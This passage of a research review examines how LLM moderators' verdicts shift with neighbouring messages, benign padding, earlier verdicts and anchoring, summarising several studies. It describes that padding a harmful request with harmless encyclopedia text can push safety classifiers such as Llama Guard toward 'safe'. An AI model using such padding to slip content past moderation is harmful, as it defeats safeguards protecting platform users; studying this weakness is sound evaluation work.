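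GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, ranked documents better than any scorer that Frohmann and colleagues had trained, but it was still sensitive to document order. The sets it selected under two different orders overlapped by only 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the team's most stable scorer. Some of that gap may be ordinary run-to-run variation in GPT-5.4, which the team checked on only three queries.

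### How much the choice of neighbours matters

For the five smaller models on harm and grading, the order of the neighbours accounts for 62% to 80% of the effect of a new list, measured in flips after the reweighting. The message's position accounts for 5% to 17%, and the choice of neighbours for 0% to 14%.

These shares make order look more dominant than it is in the hidden scores. Flips grow with the square root of the variance, so the first bit of variance produces the most flips. For Qwen3-8B on harm, order supplies 52% of the variance that a new list adds, but that alone produces about √0.52, or 72%, of the flips, leaving about 28% for everything else. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report shares of the variance in hidden scores, which the table gives for harm, in percent.

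| Model | Order | Slot | Neighbours (95% interval) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69 | 9 | 11 (−3 to 24) | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 23 | 25 (14 to 35) | 0 |
| Gemma-4 (small) | 49 | 32 | 16 (3 to 27) | 3 |
| Granite | 56 | 26 | 24 (13 to 33) | −5 |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 65 | 25 | 1 (−12 to 12) | 9 |

A true share cannot be negative, so Granite's −5 is an estimation error and shows how rough these numbers are. Order matters most for every model. The neighbours' share is less certain, and its intervals for Qwen3-4B and GLM-4 include zero.

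On the measure that Xie and Alanwar chose before the experiment, the neighbours had a larger role, between 22% and 44% on harm and grading, and the result passed the test they had set. But that measure counted the interaction as part of the neighbours' effect and gave the first slot too much weight. With the slots weighted correctly, the range fell to 10–30%, and the result no longer passed. When they added the items that had kept their slots by chance, it passed again. They call the outcome borderline.

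A later experiment settled most of the doubt. The same five models judged every list from two random divisions in nine different orders, which allowed a much more precise comparison between reshuffling a list and giving its messages new neighbours. Neighbours accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance (17% overall), and the interval excluded zero for every model on both tasks. Still, new neighbours changed only about 0.8 to 1.6 more verdicts per hundred than reshuffling the old ones.

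Order and slot also accounted for most of the variance in three of the four larger models. For the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, a new list changed the results too little to split the variance reliably.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, independently reached a similar result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the relevant documents from a small list. For each search query, they put one relevant document in a list with nine others and ran 30 trials under each of three conditions: the identical list every time, the same documents in shuffled order, and new neighbours in random order. The variance of the verdict on the relevant document averaged 0.062 for the identical list, 0.103 for the shuffled list and 0.113 with new neighbours. Doubling these figures gives approximate flip rates of 12%, 21%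 and 23%.

More than half of the total variance was therefore present even when the input stayed the same, because this model picked its tokens partly at random. Shuffling added 36% of the total and new neighbours another 9%. Excluding the randomness, new neighbours account for about a fifth of the variance, close to the 17% in Xie and Alanwar's later experiment. Huang and colleagues' shuffles also moved the target, so their figure for order includes the effect of the target's position. They call the split only a heuristic, since the sources of variance are not fully independent. With lists of two documents, shuffling added only 16%, while new neighbours still added about 9%.

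Their paper also gives an example from document search in which a neighbour changes a verdict for a good reason, by supplying a missing fact. The query asks about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that sea urchins can destroy kelp if nothing eats them, but does not mention otters. It may look irrelevant alone, but it is clearly relevant next to a passage explaining that otters eat urchins. In moderation, a stranger's question about bread flour supplies no facts about Ana, so any change it causes in the verdict is an error.

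Frohmann and colleagues split the variance differently. After they removed the effects of a document's position and of which of several prompts it was in, more than four fifths of the variance in an untrained model's scores remained. They attribute this remainder mainly to the other documents in the prompt, although it may include other interactions. This remainder combines what Xie and Alanwar call order and choice of neighbours, so the two studies agree that the target's own position is the smaller source of variance.

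### What an order check can miss

The imaginary moderator that flags the five most aggressive messages passes an order check perfectly, even though its verdict on Ana's message depends on the other messages in the list.

For the models that Xie and Alanwar tested, this gap hardly matters, because reshuffling already reveals most of the flips and all of these models fail the check. It matters once a moderator is insensitive to order. The crudest way to achieve this is to have the software sort every list, for example by message number, before it builds the prompt. Shuffled input then produces the same prompt and verdicts. But a new message can still move everything after it to another slot, and the moderator still reads the new message with the rest.

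A more thorough method changes how the model processes its prompt. Normally, a language model processes each token using all the tokens before it, and numbers the tokens by position. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) have the model process each item in a set without access to the others, and restart the position numbers from the same value for each item. They prove that the order of the items then cannot affect the output. The text after the items, including the model's answer, still draws on all of them. A moderator built this way would have a flip rate of zero under reordering, apart from numerical noise, but could still give Ana a different verdict if one neighbour changed.

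A model trained to ignore order still depends somewhat on the other items. Frohmann and colleagues trained a scorer to give documents the same scores in different orders, then replaced one document in a pool of 100 and looked only at the 99 that remained. The ten highest-ranked documents changed in 36% of cases, compared with 65% for a scorer with ordinary training. Training on order therefore reduced the effect of replacing a document, even though the scorer had never seen such replacements in training. Taking out a document also moved the later ones up a slot, so the test changed positions as well as neighbours.

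*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a system that ranks products or other items for recommendation. It scores each candidate using only the shared context and the candidate itself, and it gives every candidate the same position numbers. Reordering the candidates or changing a candidate's neighbours therefore cannot change that candidate's score.

A tester has to replace the neighbours to tell these designs apart. Keeping the target in its slot and giving it 24 new neighbours is enough to detect the moderator that flags the five most aggressive messages. Drawing new random lists also tests the effect of the slot. Xie and Alanwar prove that, without numerical noise, the expected flip rate between two random lists is zero only if every verdict is separable, a guarantee that shuffling does not provide.

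## What benign surrounding text does to a verdict

On an ordinary chat platform, the other messages in a list with a borderline one are usually all harmless, unlike in the random lists of Xie and Alanwar's main experiment. Harmless text might make a moderator more lenient, because the prompt as a whole looks innocent, or stricter, because the doubtful message stands out. Researchers have tested this by adding harmless text, though not always in a form that resembles chat.

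### Encyclopedia passages around a request

She and colleagues studied moderators that screen users' requests to a chatbot and its answers. Many chatbots search for documents related to a request and paste them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A moderator that receives the request after this step also reads the documents.

The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets and attached five English Wikipedia passages to each, choosing those that best matched its wording. Five moderators judged every request with and without the passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general-purpose OpenAI models given Llama Guard's instructions. All five ran at temperature 0.

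The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across moderators. Every request was harmful, so each change from "unsafe" to "safe" was a new miss. On average, 72% of a moderator's changed verdicts were new misses and the rest were new catches, and the share of harmful requests that the moderators missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

About half of that rise comes from one moderator, Llama Guard 4. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and 90% of those changes were new misses, so its miss rate must have risen by 24 × (0.90 − 0.10), or about 19 points. That leaves an average rise of about 4 points for the other four moderators. She et al. do not report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice, so the 3% at the bottom of the range may be partly noise.

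The researchers then tested verdicts on responses. Eight language models answered the requests with the passages in view, producing 54,179 responses. The moderators judged each response twice, once after the plain request and once after the request with its passages. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The researchers had no labels for the responses, so they checked 150 flips by hand, and 64% of these replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

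A moderator that was steady on requests was not always steady on responses. gpt-oss-20b had the second-lowest flip rate on requests but the highest on responses, while Llama Guard 4 was the least steady of the three Llama Guards on requests and the steadiest on responses. A platform therefore has to test a moderator on the specific task it will perform.

### Which part of the added text matters

A single passage caused most of the flips. When She and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten, gpt-oss-20b's flip rate on responses was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other moderators' flip rates on responses rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. On requests, only Llama Guard 4's flip rate depended much on the number of passages.

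When the researchers added the first passage, they also put the request into a template that tells a chatbot to answer the question using its own knowledge and the documents. The plain request had no template, and the researchers report no test of the template without passages. Some of the jump between zero passages and one may therefore come from the template.

Adding more passages had a clearer effect on the direction of the flips. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful requests were new misses, compared with 95% with ten passages. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%.

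Using random passages instead of matching ones did not reliably reduce flips. On requests, random passages caused fewer flips for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. On responses, they lowered the flip rate of four moderators by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Text on the same subject as the target may cause slightly more flips, but unrelated text still causes many. A second search method, which matches passages by meaning instead of by words, also lowered most flip rates but did not eliminate flips.

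The passages also changed verdicts on harmless requests. She and colleagues tested 1,569 of these requests from two test sets that other researchers had built to provoke false alarms, and about 14% of the verdicts flipped. This time only 33% of the flips were new errors. Most of the others corrected a false alarm, so the passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request was harmful. She and colleagues call this a benign-context bias and suggest that moderators may associate informational prose with safe content, or may fall back on "safe" when a prompt becomes complicated.

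Neither remedy tested helped much. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on responses. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the five moderators to ignore the passages reduced flips on responses for all of them and on requests for three. On requests, however, new misses made up a larger share of the remaining flips for four of the five.

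### How far this resembles chat

In the test on requests, the harmless passages were inside the message the moderator had to judge. The closest equivalent in chat is a user who pastes an encyclopedia article above a threat. Platforms should worry about this, since the sender controls the padding and the tests suggest it would sometimes work. But that case differs from a numbered list of messages in which "You're dead tomorrow" is a separate item and other people wrote the harmless text.

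The test on responses is closer to judging one message among others, because the instructions ask for a verdict on only the chatbot's last message and the passages are in the message before it. The push towards "safe" is much weaker in this test. Of 200 flips that the researchers checked by hand, including 50 on responses to harmless requests, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". The passages were also sometimes relevant to the responses, because the chatbots had read them before answering. A response that repeats a fact from an encyclopedia passage may deserve a different verdict from one that offers the same fact unprompted.

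The passages also differ from chat in length. Each had at least 1,000 characters, so five of them added at least 5,000 to a request that may have been one sentence long. Twenty-four chat messages of 40 characters each total only 960. The passages are also continuous, factual prose, which chat almost never is. If moderators associate such prose with safe content, a list of jokes and complaints about parcels may not have the same effect.

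The results of She and colleagues show that harmless text can change a moderator's verdict, even when the instructions clearly mark the target. The size of the effect, and probably its direction, could differ in chat.

### Borderline comments with chosen neighbours

In a test within their earlier study of Chinese moderation data, Xie and Alanwar used real comments as the surrounding text. They chose 144 comments that were borderline for a closed commercial model and put them in lists of 16 with either benign or harmful neighbours. Each borderline comment appeared in three positions, with two draws of neighbours. The closed model and the five smaller open models from the main experiment judged these lists.

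Unlike a chatbot, the closed model, Jev, writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) explains that software sends it a text and questions with fixed answer options. Jev answers each question separately by returning a probability for each option. Neighbouring messages can therefore influence its verdicts only through their text.

Jev is also a reasonable choice for such a test. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that Jev performs competitively with specialised systems in several moderation tasks. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed between two identical runs.

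The neighbouring messages affected the verdicts of Jev and four open models. The exception was GLM-4, whose probabilities moved but rarely reached the threshold for a flag. Xie and Alanwar had picked the comments because they were borderline for Jev, and these comments may not have been borderline for GLM-4.

The question about each comment originally included the phrase "read in context", which a model could take as an invitation to use the other comments. The effect remained when the phrase was removed, and also when the question quoted the target comment.

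Xie and Alanwar do not report which way the verdicts changed. Their paper gives no separate flag rates for benign and harmful neighbours, and they have not released the data. The only figure for the size of the effect is indirect. Even after they averaged each comment's results over six lists, 10% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the model, still differed from the verdict given alone. The experiment shows that neighbours affect verdicts on borderline comments, but not whether benign neighbours make a flag less or more likely.

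On two larger collections of Chinese comments, with ordinary mixed lists, Xie and Alanwar adjusted Jev's threshold until lists and single comments produced the same number of flags. If the lists had shifted every score by the same amount, this adjustment would have eliminated the changed verdicts. Instead, the share of changed verdicts went from 6.5% to 6.6% on one collection and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other, which shows that the lists had changed how Jev ranked the comments by severity.

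### Harmful sentences in long lists

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the amount of harmless text. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists and asked three open models to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, mostly from Twitter and Wikipedia. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and between 5% and 50% of the text was harmful. The study used 128 random lists for each setting.

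The models found fewer of the harmful sentences in a list when harmless ones were added and the number of harmful ones stayed the same. They also found fewer in longer lists in general. Among lists of the same length, they found a larger share of the harmful sentences when the list contained more of them. These patterns held for all three models, and for Qwen and Mistral they continued up to 30,000 tokens.

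In lists of 1,500 tokens where a quarter of the text was harmful, the models did best when all the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last third. Mistral was a partial exception because it did slightly better with the middle third on two of the collections. All three models found openly harmful sentences more easily than hints and coded language.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser conclude that models perform best when about a quarter of the text is harmful, as measured by a combined score for harmful and harmless sentences. As the harmful share of the text increased further, up to 50%, the models continued to find a larger share of the harmful sentences but became worse at passing harmless ones.

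Their precision figures (the share of flags that are correct) also need care, because precision rises with the share of harmful text even if no verdict changes. Judging sentences alone, Llama 3 flagged 89% of the hateful ones and, by the published rates, about 60% of the harmless ones. If it flagged sentences in a list at the same rates, 7% of its flags would be correct when 5% of the sentences were hateful, and 60% when half were. The share of harmful sentences found is clearer evidence of how neighbouring sentences affect verdicts.

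At the same error rates, Llama 3 would flag about 61% of the sentences in a list where 5% are hateful. In the actual lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the share that was hateful. The surrounding harmless sentences removed a great many false alarms along with some correct flags, as She and colleagues also saw with requests.

Part of this leniency may come from the answer format. The models answered yes or no for a single sentence, but for a list they wrote only the numbers of the harmful sentences, so any sentence they left out counted as harmless. Comparisons between lists with different shares of harmful text avoid this problem because the answer format was the same.

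### Dilution, comparison and distraction

These results suggest three possible explanations. Under *dilution*, the verdict partly reflects how harmful the whole prompt seems, so harmless text lowers the chance of a flag. Under *comparison*, the moderator judges a message against the messages around it, so harmless text raises that chance. Under *distraction*, extra text makes the moderator less accurate on the target message, whatever the text contains. The table shows how each would affect the verdict on a borderline message.

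| Explanation | Among harmless neighbours | Among harmful neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | More likely to pass | More likely to get a flag |
| Comparison | More likely to get a flag | More likely to pass |
| Distraction | Errors in both directions | Errors in both directions |

Xie and Alanwar cite 1965 work by the psychologist Allen Parducci, which found that people rate items relative to the range of items they see. Suppose that Ana's message has a severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the worst message in a list with severities ranging from 0 to 4, but a quarter of the way up in a list ranging from 2 to 10.

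Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, found such an effect in language models that rated search results. The models scored each document in a batch from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant, and ended with four or eight that people had rated 2. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of ten queries.

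GPT-4 scored eight documents for relevance after seeing eight others. The later documents averaged 2.06 when the earlier ones were irrelevant and 1.29 when they were highly relevant. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, the averages were 2.11 and 1.01. Chen and colleagues call this *threshold priming*, after a 2013 study by Scholer and colleagues in which people rated documents more highly if they had first seen ones of low relevance.

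Llama 2 70B showed the effect in the shortest batches, where its scores averaged 2.04 after irrelevant documents and 1.65 after highly relevant ones. In the longest batches the difference reversed slightly, to 1.70 and 1.75. The experiment also can't show what the models were comparing the final documents with, because they scored every document in the batch and their own earlier high or low scores were in the context too.

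If models judge harm by comparison, as they do relevance, a borderline message should look worse after harmless ones. There is some evidence of comparison in moderation, but only for harmful surroundings. Yue and Vance found that Haiku and Qwen caught fewer toxic replies when the parent comment was also toxic. In long lists, however, Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models found a larger share of the harmful sentences when more of the neighbours were harmful. This is what dilution predicts and the opposite of what comparison predicts. The lists were the same length, so length can't explain the result.

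Dilution also fits the shift towards "safe" in the results of She and colleagues, but distraction can produce the same shift. Suppose a moderator flags 80 of 100 harmful requests, and added text turns 10 of its verdicts, at random, into coin tosses. On average, eight of the 10 were flags, four of which become passes, and two were passes, one of which becomes a flag. Four fifths of the flips are then new misses, even though the coin tosses are equally likely to give either verdict. Since most moderators flag most harmful requests, the finding that an average of 72% of flips were new misses is weak evidence for dilution.

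The change with the number of passages is much better evidence that more harmless text made Llama Guard 4 more lenient, not just less accurate. The proportion of new misses rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Coin tosses would produce the same proportion in both cases, because the moderator's verdicts on the plain requests are the same.

Distraction better explains the flips on responses, which went almost equally in both directions. It also explains why the models found fewer harmful sentences in longer lists even when the share of harmful text stayed the same. The models may have done better on the first third of a list because they handle early text more reliably, whereas neither dilution nor comparison explains this result. However, the simplest version of distraction, in which the moderator loses track of the target, does not fit the results for the Chinese comments, where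 quoting the target made no decisive difference.

All three explanations can be true of one moderator, and the kind of answer it is asked for may affect which one dominates. The models that became more lenient around harmless text were making yes-or-no decisions or picking out the harmful items, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for a score on every item, which may encourage comparison. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, putting Ana's message in a list about baking and parcels could make a moderator that lists violations more likely to pass it, and one that rates every message from 0 to 4 more likely to flag it.

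Xie and Alanwar's design with chosen neighbours could test this. The test would require counting the flags each target message gains and loses among harmless neighbours and among harmful ones of the same length, once when the model is asked for ratings and once when it is asked for a list of violations. A third set of neighbours, made of meaningless filler, would show how much of the effect is distraction.

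## The moderator's own earlier verdicts

The threshold-priming experiment by Chen and colleagues left open whether the earlier documents or the model's own earlier scores had shifted the later scores. For lists of messages, Xie and Alanwar tested the effects of the texts and the verdicts separately, changing one while keeping the other fixed.

### Swapping verdicts and texts

A language model continues from inserted text just as it does from its own. Software can therefore stop the model just before it writes the target's rating, edit the prompt or the answer so far, and read the probability of each possible rating.

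Xie and Alanwar did this with 200 comments and 200 students' answers. They placed each target among 24 random neighbours, in slot 13 and separately in the last slot. They also had the model judge a second list with other neighbours. They then replaced the earlier verdicts in the first list with those from the second, replaced the neighbours' texts, or did both. They counted a comment as flagged if ratings of 2 or more had a combined probability of at least one half.

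Suppose Ana's list begins with a question about bread flour, which the model rated 0, and the other list begins with an insult, which it rated 2. If only the verdicts are swapped, Ana's list begins with the bread question rated 2, and if only the texts are swapped, it begins with the insult rated 0. If both are swapped, it begins with the insult rated 2, so the text and verdict match again.

The table shows how many harm verdicts changed, in percent.

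| Model | Verdicts swapped | Texts swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 (small) | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Granite | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 23 | 20 | 15 |

Across harm and grading, swapping the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, swapping the texts changed 9% to 26%, and swapping both changed 9% to 22%. When the researchers stopped the model without editing anything, it gave its original rating 97.8% to 99.5% of the time, so the procedure has little effect. All five models used both their earlier verdicts and the neighbouring messages' texts, since ignoring the verdicts would have produced a zero in the first column of the table and ignoring the texts would have produced a zero in the second.

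### Why the two effects overlap

Making both swaps changed 10% of Qwen3-8B's harm verdicts, compared with the roughly 27% expected if the swaps had independent effects. In all ten combinations of model and task, the double swap changed fewer decisions than the two single swaps added together, and in seven it changed fewer than either one alone.

The reason seems to be that a double swap leaves a coherent list, while a single swap leaves ratings that do not fit the messages. Write p(A, B) for the probability of a flag when the texts come from list A and the earlier verdicts from list B. If texts and verdicts each added their own fixed amount to this probability, then

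p(B, B) − p(B, A) − p(A, B) + p(A, A) = 0.

In the experiment, this quantity was far from zero. In nine of the ten combinations, its mean square was roughly double that of the change from a single swap, as it would be if the four lists were unrelated. Changing only the texts or only the verdicts therefore changes the probability almost as much as replacing the whole list.

The sum could fail simply because probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a weaker condition. Under this condition, the effects of the texts and verdicts add up on some hidden scale, and the probability of a flag rises with that scale. List B's texts must then push the probability in the same direction whichever verdicts accompany them, so the two coherent lists cannot both give a higher probability than the two mixed ones, or both a lower one.

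But this happened by more than 0.2 in 349 of 3,991 cases (8.7%). Numerical noise can explain about 60 of these, or 115 on the most pessimistic estimate. In 95% of the 349 cases, the probabilities from the mixed lists were closer to 0.5. For example, two coherent lists might give 0.90 and 0.85, while the mixed ones give 0.60 and 0.55.

Mismatched texts and verdicts thus make a model less certain, which can be enough to flip a borderline verdict. This does not happen in ordinary use, where a model's earlier verdicts are always about the messages in front of it. The single swaps show that both texts and verdicts influence the model, but they probably overstate the strength of each effect, and they cannot show how much of a list's influence comes from each.

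### Habit or example

Xie and Alanwar also tried an edit that kept the verdicts plausible, replacing the earlier verdicts in a list with those the model had given the same messages when judging each alone. This changed 5% to 12% of harm verdicts. Part of the difference between judging alone and judging in lists may therefore arise because the list changes the verdict on one message, and that verdict then affects the next. Having the model give its verdict on the target message before any other changed 6% to 18% of harm verdicts.

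Some of the more extreme edits suggest that the verdict channel is not simply habit, the tendency of a model that has written a row of 0s to write another. When the researchers set every earlier verdict to 0 and left the neighbours' texts in place, Qwen3-4B changed 62% of its harm verdicts. It normally flags about 60% of comments in lists, so it may have passed nearly everything. When they also replaced each neighbour's text with a dash, it changed only 13%. The figure fell from 69% to 10% for Qwen3-8B and from 53% to 16% for GLM-4. It fell less for Granite and rose for Gemma.

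For the two Qwen models and GLM-4, the earlier ratings seem to work more like worked examples than like a habit. A rating of 0 suggests a very lenient standard when it is given to an abusive comment, but not when it is given to a dash. Xie and Alanwar draw no conclusions from rows of identical verdicts, because the models would not write them for these comments. On an ordinary chat platform, however, a moderator should give 24 harmless messages a row of 0s. If verdicts work as examples, those correct 0s should affect the rating of Ana's message much less than incorrect ones would. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it used neighbours from a hate-speech collection and the paper does not report which way the edited verdicts moved.

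### One verdict per turn

Temkit had 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models, give verdicts one at a time in a running conversation, in about 84,000 calls. The models judged whether forum comments were appropriate, whether code was ready for use and whether meals were healthy. Each domain had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven ambiguous.

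Every model judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, with ten runs per condition. Temkit built these turns from other items in the same domain and their correct answers, which it presented as the model's own. In one kind of history about 90% of the answers were "no", in another about 90% were "yes", and in a balanced history the two were equally common. A mostly-"no" history also consists mostly of bad items, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the texts and the answers.

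In the moderation domain, "yes" means a comment is appropriate. A mostly-"yes" history is therefore a conversation in which nine out of ten comments are harmless and the moderator has passed them. This is very close to the situation in which a borderline message follows a run of ordinary chat, so the direction of the history's effect matters a great deal here.

### Which way the answers moved

Temkit concludes that models drift towards the answer that prevails in the conversation, and that history of any kind also pushes them towards "no". The paper's own formula implies something else. It defines a bias score as

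score = P(r | history) − P(r | alone),

where r is "no" for mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and "yes" for mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that the model answered "no" *less* often than it did for the item alone.

The table converts the scores into changes in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points. The last column comes from the coefficients of a regression that Temkit ran across all three domains.

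| History | Average score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.11 | +11 | +21 |
| Balanced | −0.10 | +10 | +16 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.05 | +5 | +4 |

All three kinds of history made the models more approving. Two other results in the paper are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 when it reviewed code without any history, and that probability rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. Temkit also lists the five ambiguous forum comments on which this model's verdicts changed most after ten mostly-"no" turns, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" The model called each of the five inappropriate in all ten runs when it judged the comment alone, and appropriate in all ten runs after the history.

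The verdicts in these five cases reversed completely, although Temkit describes them as resistance to the history. A model that resisted would have kept its original answer and scored zero. A general move towards "yes" also explains why Temkit found that models seemed to follow a history that agreed with an item's correct answer and to oppose one that disagreed with it. The correct answer to most of the test items is "yes", because Temkit coded the ambiguous ones that way. For these items, more "yes" answers count as following a mostly-"yes" history and opposing a mostly-"no" one.

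The claim that models copy the prevailing answer therefore does not hold for the average model. If anything, models tended slightly toward the opposite answer, since ambiguous items gained far more approval after mostly bad items than after mostly good ones. This fits comparison, the effect behind threshold priming, but comparison does not explain why approval also rose slightly after mostly good items.

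The mixed definition also makes the paper's pooled averages hard to interpret. If every history raised the share of "yes" by 9 points, the three scores would be −0.09, −0.09 and +0.09, and their average would be −0.03. The overall effect of −0.17 standard deviations combines scores in this way, so it can be smaller than the actual shift toward one answer.

### What this means for moderation

For moderation, the pooled effect was d = −0.12, where d is the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Its 95% interval just reaches zero, and 89.1% of the combinations of model, comment and history showed no change. Because of the mixed definition, the minus sign does not show whether moderators became stricter or more lenient. However, it is evidence against simple copying, which would have produced positive scores after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories.

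The paper gives no separate moderation result for mostly-"yes" histories. Someone could calculate it from Temkit's published raw answers, which record the domain and the kind of history for every call. The closest figures are averages over comments, code and meals. After mostly-"yes" histories, approval rose by about 4 points for ambiguous items and by less than half a point for clearly bad ones.

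If comments follow that average, a run of harmless chat would turn a few borderline flags into passes and leave obvious threats flagged. She and colleagues saw similar leniency when they added encyclopedia passages. But code review showed the largest effects of the three domains and may dominate the average. Moderation contributed only seven ambiguous comments, too few to represent the range of borderline messages on a real platform.

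### Length, uncertainty and missing answers

Five earlier turns had about the same effect as fifty. This result does not depend on the sign problem, because the correlation between history length and score was close to zero within each kind of history (between −0.05 and +0.03). If moderation follows the same pattern, restarting the session every 50 messages would help little, since most of the effect would return within a few turns. To avoid the effect, a platform would need to use a fresh prompt for every message.

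Temkit also reports that the position of earlier turns does not matter. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B reviewed code after 50 turns, of which five were mostly "no" and 45 were balanced. The average score was between −0.36 and −0.39 whether the five turns were at the start, at the end or spread out. But the same models averaged about −0.38 on the same code after 50 balanced turns. The five turns may have had no effect in any position, so the test is weak evidence about whether position matters.

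In a more informative control, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced judgements with factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer. The share of "no" then fell by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano, which could be chance, and by 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 points after the balanced judgements. Earlier judgements therefore had a much larger effect than the same number of turns of unrelated conversation. The verdicts may not fully explain the difference, because replacing the judgements also removed all the other code from the conversation.

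Models' verdicts shifted most on items they were uncertain about. Temkit measured uncertainty from the ten answers a model gave to an item judged alone. The effect was −0.36 standard deviations for the most uncertain group and −0.15 for items that always got the same answer. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the score, but chance inflates this figure. If a model answers "yes" to an item half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by 18 points on average even when nothing has changed. An item that always gets the same answer will show no difference. The averages for the two groups are more reliable because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. A model can still change its verdict on an item it was certain about, as the five reversed comments show.

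About 7% of the answers were unreadable, and two thirds of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often replied that the answer depended on something. Such replies are probably most common for borderline items, where the history matters most. The way hedged answers are read also affects the measured effect. Temkit's original software tended to count them as "no". A version that treated them more evenly moved 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes", and the measured effect for moderation went from −0.07 to −0.12.

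In a smaller experiment, the earlier verdicts were the model's own. Three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation. When the items ran from clearly good through ambiguous to clearly bad, the share of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fifteenth item. Temkit suggests that the verdicts reinforced each other, but acknowledges that the order of the items could explain the rise, since even a moderator with no memory would say "no" more often as the items got worse. When good and bad items alternated, there was no clear trend. The verdicts still differed from those given when the items were judged alone, and Temkit again interprets the difference as a move towards "no", though the sign of the difference is again uncertain.

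### An earlier verdict on the same message

Sometimes the earlier verdict concerns the target itself. If Ana appeals, a platform might ask a moderator to judge her message again, with the original decision in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited.

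An older classifier had misjudged 222 of the samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 samples, the researchers invented a false earlier label. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76% to 68%, and 17 of the 167 verdicts it had previously got right changed to the false label. The prompts with labels also described the sample as a revision and gave an attempt number. Calling it a revision without showing a label did not reduce corrections, so the label is the most likely cause.

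With this kind of anchoring, a model's new verdict moves towards an earlier verdict on the same message. In Temkit's conversations, the earlier verdicts were on other messages, and on average they did not move models towards the prevailing answer.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a random earlier score below 4 in the prompt. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when the earlier score was included. On one text that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. An instruction to disregard such information prevented the loss of accuracy on the campaign samples, but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text of the 20 where the researchers tried it.

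## How far the same test repeats itself

A platform can send Ana's message to the same moderator twice, with the same policy and surrounding messages, and get two different verdicts. The model may pick its tokens partly at random, or other customers' requests may change how a chip rounds its sums. The provider may also have replaced the model without changing its name, or the platform may have changed the software that reads the answers. A tester who ignores these causes will attribute changes in verdict to the surrounding messages when they would have happened anyway.

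### Chance in the choice of tokens

Above temperature 0, a model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the likelier one. If a moderator flags a message with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it flags with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If a model has a 0.6 probability of flagging a message at temperature 1, two runs disagree 48% of the time at that temperature, 43% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.1. The model's preference for a flag is equally weak in all three cases, so runs at a low temperature can agree even when the model is uncertain.

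Kumar and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make GPT-3.5's answers deterministic. This removes the random draw, but rounding in the computation can still make the answers vary.

### Rounding and server traffic

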